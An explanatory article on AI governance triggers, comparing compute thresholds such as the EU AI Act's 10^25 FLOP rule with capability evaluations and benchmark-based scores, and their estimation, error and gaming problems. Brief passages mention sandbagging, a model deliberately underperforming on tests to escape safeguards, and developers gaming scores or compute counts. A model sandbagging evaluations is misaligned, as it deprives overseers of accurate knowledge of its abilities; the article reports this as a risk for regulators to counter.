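# General-capability triggers and domain-specific triggers in AI governance

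## What a regulatory trigger is and how the two kinds differ

A regulatory trigger is a condition that brings a rule, a test or a safeguard into force. Rules for advanced artificial intelligence need triggers because few of their requirements would make sense for every program that learns from data. Two triggers now in use show how different they can be. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies a set of protections to any model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

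The European rule is a general-capability trigger, which relies on a proxy for how capable a model is overall. Training computation is one such proxy, and an average score on a broad set of tests or the size of the developer can also serve. The European condition contains a number and doesn't mention weapons, and an official can apply it without testing the model. Anthropic's rule is a domain-specific trigger, which depends on one dangerous capability. Its condition names a weapon without giving a number, and somebody has to test the model to apply it. Some rules combine features of both kinds. For example, a limit on computation that covers only models of biological data counts operations but targets one danger.

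### What the two kinds measure

A model is a large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers as the model processes data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, in the format that computers use for decimals. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is an amount rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* roughly compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

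According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or about 1,000 of them a year.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, an older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do one particular harmful thing, or help a person do it. It may include a benchmark, such as a set of questions about handling viruses, but it often includes other kinds of tests too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, lists red-teaming and human uplift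 studies among its examples. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Human uplift studies compare how people perform with and without the model's help.

A low evaluation score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, a problem that doesn't arise when counting operations. The chapter therefore requires elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, to be at least as skilled as a likely misuser could manage. It also requires precautions against sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test.

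### Proxies, presumptions and errors

A threshold is the value at which a trigger takes effect, and a proxy is a quantity that a rule uses in place of the one its makers care about. Training compute is a proxy because computation isn't harmful in itself. Heim and Koessler link it to risk through three correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss (less error in their predictions), models with lower loss tend to have greater capability (the ability to carry out real tasks), and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each correlation is loose. Some abilities seem to arrive in jumps, and risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can withstand them. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

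A domain-specific trigger starts further along this chain, but it does not reach the end. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. A test of the model's skill bears most directly on P. It reveals much less about N, which depends on who can get hold of the model. Anterola and colleagues accordingly multiply the result by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's own service. The factor can rise above 1 for a model that anyone may download, since users can then copy it and strip out its protections. The same evaluation score can thus go with quite different amounts of danger.

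Because proxies can be wrong, a rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a model's capabilities are uncertain. The AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows automatically from a fact unless the affected party disproves it. Here the fact is the operation count, and the conclusion is that the model's capabilities are on a par with those of the most advanced models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer may contest the classification by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such capabilities. A company policy can also assign this burden. Anthropic placed a new Claude model under stricter protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model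 could help a novice build a biological weapon, one of its leaders told TIME for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Under its policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the protections.

A trigger can fail to catch a dangerous model (a miss) or catch a harmless one (a false alarm). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) alleges a miss. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, was trained with a tenth of the computation that the European rule sets as its threshold, but the paper argues that the Commission has grounds to designate it anyway. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a possible false alarm. If the Act covered all of the most advanced models, it would cover even one whose guardrails were so good that it posed no systemic risk. The paper avoids this result by reading the Act more narrowly.

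Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of 100 models are dangerous, and that a compute threshold catches 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. The threshold then produces one miss and 16 false alarms. A lower threshold that caught 40 models might include the fifth dangerous one, but it would then produce 35 false alarms. To reduce both errors together, a regulator needs a measure that correlates more closely with danger. Until it has one, whether 16 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the models that are wrongly caught.

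### Four jobs for a trigger

The mildest effect a trigger can have is to bring a developer under a set of rules. Entry triggers, such as the 10^25 figure, do this. They are also common outside AI. Heim and Koessler mention ecological risk assessments at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begin by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and go on to a thorough study only if it does.

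Reaching a trigger can also require a developer to run tests. In its chapter, the European Commission asks developers to name "trigger points" at which they will run quick evaluations over a model's life. Developers can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things, so a general measure can set off a domain-specific test.

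Safeguard triggers determine which protective measures a covered model needs. The chapter bases these triggers on capability. Developers who follow it define measurable tiers for each of the main risks, state what protections each tier would require, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The most drastic use of a trigger is to stop development or release. The chapter tells developers to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. Many companies have written similar conditions into their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve such policies and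 for halting development in eight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using a compute threshold to stop development or release instead, arguing that capability tests cannot detect kinds of failure nobody yet knows about.

A proxy that is good enough for entry may not be good enough to trigger safeguards. If the 16 harmless models in the invented example merely enter the system, their developers file notices and run tests, and the tests can clear the models. But if the same threshold imposed the final safeguards, the developers would have to apply protections that none of the 16 models need. The threshold also wouldn't help anyone choose the right protections, because a model that can break into computer networks calls for different restrictions from one that can guide work on a virus, and both may have the same operation count. Heim and Koessler conclude that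 cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They accept that compute alone can trigger some precautions, such as security against theft of the model, provided that the developer may drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Conversely, an evaluation that works well for choosing safeguards makes an awkward entry trigger. Someone must already have a duty to test a model before there is a result to act on, and it is hardly practical for a regulator to test every model just to decide which ones need testing. Heim and Koessler (2024) ruled out capability evaluations as a first filter for the time being because regulators could not measure capabilities easily or early enough.

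### Five criteria for comparing triggers

Five questions apply to any trigger, whichever job it does:

1. How many dangerous models does it miss?
2. How many false alarms does it raise?
3. How early can anyone measure it?
4. Can outsiders check the measurement?
5. How easily can a developer, or the model itself, game it?

A trigger based on compute can apply earlier than one based on evaluations. Companies plan large training runs in detail and can estimate the total compute before they start. Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act's recitals expect developers to know in advance that they will cross the compute threshold. Evaluations require at least a partly trained model. This difference matters most for protections that have to be in place during training, such as defences against theft.

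Outsiders can also check compute fairly easily. Heim and Koessler note that the firms that rent out data-centre chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing its code or data. For dangerous capabilities, Anterola and colleagues find that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even the company can find this hard to judge. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for the automation of AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

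Compute thresholds and evaluations can both be gamed. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a lower score on a particular benchmark might get it without reducing the model's real ability much. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes techniques that let a developer reach the same ability with less training by using more computation each time the model is run. Better algorithms have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler reasonably count these as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the result is still a capable model below the threshold. Evaluations can understate a model's ability if the developer makes little effort to elicit it or the model sandbags.

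How much each criterion matters depends on what the trigger is for. An entry trigger has to work early and from the outside. False alarms are acceptable as long as tests follow, but misses are serious because a model that never enters the system may never undergo a required test. A safeguard trigger can come later and use evidence that takes longer to gather, but it has to identify the right danger.

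### Capability as one quantity or several

How often the two kinds of trigger would give different results depends on whether capability is one quantity or several. By analogy, a teacher looking for strong chemists in a class can use average marks as a good guide if pupils who do well in one subject do well in all of them. But if marks in different subjects vary independently, the best chemist may have a middling average, and only a chemistry exam will show it.

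If models resemble the first class, skill in biology and skill in hacking both rise with general ability. Well-placed triggers of either kind would then pick out nearly the same models, and the choice between them would depend on timing, checking and gaming. If models resemble the second class, a general trigger misses a model that is strong in one dangerous field and ordinary elsewhere, and wrongly flags one that is strong everywhere except in the dangerous fields.

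Even if general capability were a single quantity, one threshold might not suit every danger. Models could become useful for cyberattacks at one level of general ability and for weapons at another, so a single threshold would come too late for the danger that appears earlier or too early for the other. Correlations between abilities in general-purpose models are also a poor guide to specialised models. Developers train some models only on proteins or genetic sequences, and an exam in 57 subjects would reveal almost nothing about what those models can do.

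## Training compute as a trigger

In practice, a compute threshold applies to an estimate, because nobody counts the operations in a training run individually. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to make the estimate, one based on the design of the model and the other on the machines that trained it.

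### Two ways to count

The design method needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

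C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, N is 405 billion and D is 15.6 trillion. C is therefore about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the European threshold. For two Chinese models, the figures published by their developers give totals below the threshold.

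| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token, because the others are not used in the computation. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 operations, more than Llama's total. The formula also omits some smaller amounts of computation that grow with the length of the training texts. For Llama, a detailed calculation that includes them gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the formula does.

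The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because the chips spend much of the time waiting for data or for other calculations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that such runs usually last.

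Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference hardly matters for Llama, but Qwen2.5-72B is only a factor of 1.3 below the European threshold, so the choice of method could determine whether it crosses it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean. If a regulator wants only one figure, they prefer the hardware one, which is simple and reveals less about the model's design.

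Outsiders without the developer's data have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of models, sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, though the model's actual compute was below it.

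Both methods also leave open which computation to include. The AI Act's recitals mention pre-training (the main run on general data), fine-tuning (later training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and other companies may repeat it many times on the same model. That percentage is becoming less typical. For example, about a fifth of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, came after pre-training. Erben and colleagues would by default include all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, and would exclude discarded experiments.

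### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make much the same case for compute thresholds as the Joint Research Centre study, which Heim also worked on. Both begin with the link between compute and capability. Across 231 language models, those with more training compute made smaller errors in predicting text. Compute also helps to predict average performance over many tasks, although Erben and colleagues call this correlation weak. It does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Training compute is therefore a reasonable basis for a general-capability trigger, but it gives officials little help in judging whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

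Timing is a stronger argument for a compute trigger. A developer can estimate training compute months ahead, and with high confidence by the time it commits its chips to the main run, up to two weeks before the start.

In principle, outsiders can also check compute by comparing the developer's two estimates with each other and with the records of the company that rents out the chips. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are limited because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split a run between several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their provider. As a fallback, they propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

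The last main advantage of compute thresholds is that they spare small developers, because training runs with more operations cost more. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same run would cost about 70% less in three years.

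Erben and colleagues advised regulators to use the compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. Tracking a fixed level would require lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, while finding only the leading models would require raising it as training runs grew. Erben and colleagues recommended an immediate increase from 10^25 to 10^26 because they thought the lower threshold caught too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

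### More capability from less compute

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in about four years at the slowest, or 17 months at the fastest. A regulator could lower the threshold at the same pace, but it would then also cover many old, inefficient models. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, and would rely instead on the Commission's power to designate a model that is below the threshold. Another option is to use effective compute, which adjusts the count for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

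Differences in algorithms can also make a threshold overinclusive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Developers can also get more ability from a smaller training run by using more computation at inference, when people use the finished model. For example, the model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimal amount of computation at inference can typically reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. An ability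 that would otherwise need a training run of 10^26 operations might then need only 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold. Every answer requires the extra computation, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of people, but the expense is less of an obstacle for an attacker who has only a few hard questions.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for inference when they calculate compute. Erben and colleagues would leave most of it out of a rule for developers, because it happens after the model has reached its users, but would include it when its results feed back into training. For example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing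 threshold regime bases its obligations on training compute and none bases them on inference, but it still describes thresholds as a useful pre-screen.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can then perform much better than its own training compute would suggest, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes as a decoupling of a deployed model's capabilities from the original training run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse can reduce the training compute needed by up to tenfold, and they propose that regulators adjust for this. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could then count as 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would add the computation that the teacher performs for the student, but not the teacher's own training. If a teacher ten times the student's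 size processed every training token, it would perform 20 operations for every six in the student's own training. This would raise the student's count about fourfold, so the two methods could classify the same model differently.

The compute used to produce synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is harder to count. A developer might keep one answer out of every ten generated, or one out of every 100, so the same finished dataset can represent very different amounts of computation. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models to give answers that people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute for synthetic data that other projects could reuse, arguing that such data resembles an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals suggest counting it.

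Their advice makes the count more practical but leaves a gap. In one experiment they describe, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models still seemed less flexible than larger ones across fields. The gap is therefore more serious for a rule meant to catch one skill than for a rule meant to find the most advanced general models.

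Repeated fine-tuning can take a model's total training compute over a threshold that no single stage crosses. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later fine-tunes it four times, using 10% of that amount each time. The total is 1.26 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at 14.4%. Each round in this example falls below 15%, so regulators would have to add the rounds together for the rule to apply. Erben and colleagues similarly propose that developers need not track minor techniques in detail if together these make up less than 20% of the total.

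However, a small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A percentage rule does not address this, because it measures how much compute the developer used and not what the model learned. Erben and colleagues would supplement the compute count with a judgement about capability, by letting the regulator demand details of any technique that worries it, however little compute the technique uses.

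Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue its training instead of starting again, which is called model expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they would add the saved compute to the model's total. At the top of that range, a run of 3 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.25 × 10^25. When developers merge models, simply adding up the training compute of each can exaggerate what the combined model can do. If a developer merges several specialised versions of one model, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and then add the separate training of each version. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, they would count 10^25 and not 10^26. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, though they see no evidence that any do.

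Many of these adjustments replace a measured quantity with an estimated multiplier. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. A regulator who applied every adjustment would have a compute count that tracked capability more closely but was easier to dispute and lacked some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

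Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, raised several of these problems in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024, when no publicly known model had passed the 10^26 threshold then in force in the United States. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, she argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. She also argued that neither the American nor the European threshold had a clear scientific justification, and that neither policy explained how to count compute for newer model designs. In her view, training compute also did not account for data quality or better optimisation, and a fixed threshold would soon be obsolete.

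Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some relevant challenges but had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which, as a first filter, only have to select models for closer review. Erben and colleagues accept several of her points and offer a remedy for each. The Commission can designate small but capable models individually, setting the threshold to capture the leading models gives the number a rationale, hardware-based compute estimates work for any model design, and continuous review keeps the threshold up to date.

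These replies answer the charge that compute thresholds are useless, but they do so by narrowing the thresholds' purpose. The replies are also not entirely consistent. Erben and colleagues say there is no need to lower the threshold to cover smaller models, because designation is available, yet they also say that adjustments to the threshold should reflect improvements in data quality. If the purpose is to find the leading models, the first answer is better. The regulator must then rely on other evidence for everything below the threshold, so Hooker's objection still applies to any rule that uses compute alone.

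Her prediction of obsolescence depends on how fast the largest runs grow. According to Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. At that rate, if a threshold matched the largest run when it was set, the largest run would be ten times the threshold about 17 months later. Training Grok 4, the largest known run according to an undated Epoch AI overview, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the European threshold.

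### Fixed and relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. In an example from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The rules then apply to any new model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. If that largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

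Kumar and Manning compared the two designs by forecasting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts were as follows.

| Models caught | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
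| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The rows for the fixed thresholds are running totals, while the row for the relative threshold counts only new models. Counting only new models, the 10^25 threshold would catch roughly 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, against about 15 a year for the relative threshold. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 51 to 119 models above 10^25 and from 12 to 38 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. The relative threshold would catch between 6 and 29 new models that year. The totals are also not counts of models covered by the AI Act, since some developers will never offer theirs in Europe and some of the models may not be general-purpose.

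Epoch AI reached a similar forecast using a different method, projecting investment, chip performance and the length of training runs. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030.

Actual counts are less certain than the forecasts might suggest. Epoch AI's published list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25. Two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI believed another 22 models were below 10^25 but could not rule them out. The count of 33 falls between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so the forecast was roughly on course at that point. The number must be higher by now, but developers have become less open about their training runs, and many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels an estimate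 "Likely" in its database if it considers the figure accurate to within a factor of ten, so a model listed at 3 × 10^25 could be well below the European threshold.

A stable number of new models suits a regulator with a fixed staff. Even if the threshold rose to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the number of models above it would soon exceed their target of 10 to 20. Kumar and Manning's median projection passes 20 by the end of 2026 and reaches 81 two years later. The Commission can amend the European threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly to keep the number of models on target.

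A developer planning a run can't be sure where a relative threshold will be when the run ends. The largest developers can also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and a secret run would not move it. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general growth trend, which would make it less sensitive to any one run.

A harder problem is that a relative threshold can exempt models that are no safer than before. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would jump to 5 × 10^26, and a new model with 10^26 would escape rules that would have applied to it a month earlier. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the leaders. A model that can help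 someone make a weapon is equally dangerous however far ahead the leading model is, so a relative threshold would miss more such models each year. A relative threshold is better suited to finding unfamiliar abilities, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a specialist body, which could raise the threshold as training runs grow and still respond to a sudden improvement in algorithms.

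## Benchmark scores and user numbers as general triggers

Training compute measures what goes into a model. A regulator could instead give every model the same tests and set a threshold on the results. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows for this by including "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for evaluating capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how such a trigger might work. It is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the study on compute by Erben and colleagues.

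### Turning four test scores into one

The study's example covers 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a revised version of Massive Multitask Language Understanding, with ten possible answers to each question instead of four. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a larger mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming.

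Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis. With only two tests, one could plot each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, the dots form a long, slanting cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is the single number that preserves most of the differences between models. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. The method works the same way with four tests, except that the cloud has four dimensions.

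The regulator first has to put the tests on a common scale, or the one with the widest range of results would dominate. It subtracts each test's average from every score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A model's position is then

score = Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's result on test i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and standard deviation for that test, and vᵢ is the weight of the test in the first component. Once the regulator has analysed the 33 models, only xᵢ varies, so the sum reduces to

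score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

where P, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. An average model scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it varied least, not because it matters most. On the common scale, the four tests have nearly equal weights, from 23% to 26% of the total. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that a plain average would lose very little and would be easier to explain.

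The last step is to choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and leave the actual choice to the regulator. By July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic reference models.

### Where the two general triggers disagree

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 1.903 + 1.174 + 1.040 + 1.641 − 5.25 = 0.508. With unrounded multipliers the result is 0.52, well below GPT-4o's score. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 both score above GPT-4o. The compute threshold of 10^25 operations reverses these results, because Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it and the other two models do not.

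| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Benchmark trigger | Compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | Not caught | Caught |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Caught | Not caught |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Caught | Not caught |

A different reference model would change some of these results, but the two triggers would still cover different models. Llama used the most compute of the three but has the lowest score, so any benchmark threshold low enough to include it would also include the other two.

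*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the paper behind the method, helps explain the reversal. It applied principal component analysis to 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got much more ability than others from the same compute. A compute threshold therefore ranks the members of one family well but can misrank models from different developers. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the benchmark trigger is the better choice in these three cases, because benchmark scores reflect improvements in data and algorithms as well as size.

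### How far to trust the single number

In the European example of 33 models, the first component explains 69% of the variation in scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. Ruan and colleagues had found nearly 80% for the first component and about 97% for the first three together. One number can therefore capture most of the differences between models, but in the European example it leaves out nearly a third.

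Some of that third is probably measurement error. In the results table, Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, gets 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and 8% on MMLU-Pro. QwQ-32B-Preview gets 80% in programming and less than 3% on everything else. These scores look more like failed test runs than unusual abilities, and with only 33 models, a few such rows can noticeably change the components. The 69% is therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions capability has.

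The clearest failure is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It came 31st out of 33, far below V3, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. A regulator who relied on the table would have missed R1. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their testing of R1 was broken, describe the table as a proof of concept, and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

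They also tested how much the ranking changes when the data change, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and 0 for two unrelated ones. Random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points gave a tau of 0.91. Leaving out any one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and leaving out two gave 0.80 to 0.88. When they removed 20 of the 33 models at random and recalculated the weights, tau averaged 0.98. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs change order, and 0.80 means about 53.

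Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a trigger depends on the scores near the threshold. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have reached GPT-4o's score with about three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond. The threshold also changes with the test conditions. GPT-4o scores 44% on GPQA-diamond in the study, whereas two versions of it score 50% and 54% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models. The two sources' scores for DeepSeek-V3 are within a point of each other. Using either of Vals AI's figures for GPT-4o would raise the threshold to at least 1.20, and Qwen2.5-72B would no longer be above it unless its own score rose too.

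### Running the tests

Because some tests are expensive, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out.
2. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Those that remain take the other tests, and the regulator calculates the combined score.

The first step would dismiss 19 of the 33 models. Llama 3.1 405B would pass it but miss the GPQA-diamond minimum in the second step, although Hobbhahn and colleagues don't specify whether a model has to miss both minimums to be dismissed. In a full version, the third step would include two tests of models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task. One is a 50-task sample of SWE-Bench-verified, in which models fix faults in real software. The other is a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which covers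 machine-learning engineering.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several defences against developers who score badly on purpose. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to find offenders. To prevent low-effort testing, they specify how to run each question-and-answer test, including how many runs to average. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same method, the regulator's result replaces the developer's. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations.

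The last argument works for a company that advertises its scores, but it is weaker for a developer whose model is near the threshold, because a small drop in score would be enough to avoid the trigger. Qwen2.5-72B would fall below the threshold if it got seven more GPQA-diamond questions wrong. The three-step procedure also makes the trigger easier for stronger models to avoid. DeepSeek-V3 would have to lose more than 25 points on GPQA-diamond to bring its combined score below the threshold, but a loss of 12 points on MMLU-Pro would end the process at the first step. A regulator could reduce this risk by running every test on some randomly chosen models. Keeping the test questions secret would also help, but developers then couldn't assess their own models. None of the countermeasures deals directly with a model that underperforms of its own accord.

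Benchmark triggers require a model to test, so they are better for correcting the results of a compute threshold than for giving a regulator notice of a training run.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark stops being useful when all the leading models do equally well on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated, and replace it, once the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close.

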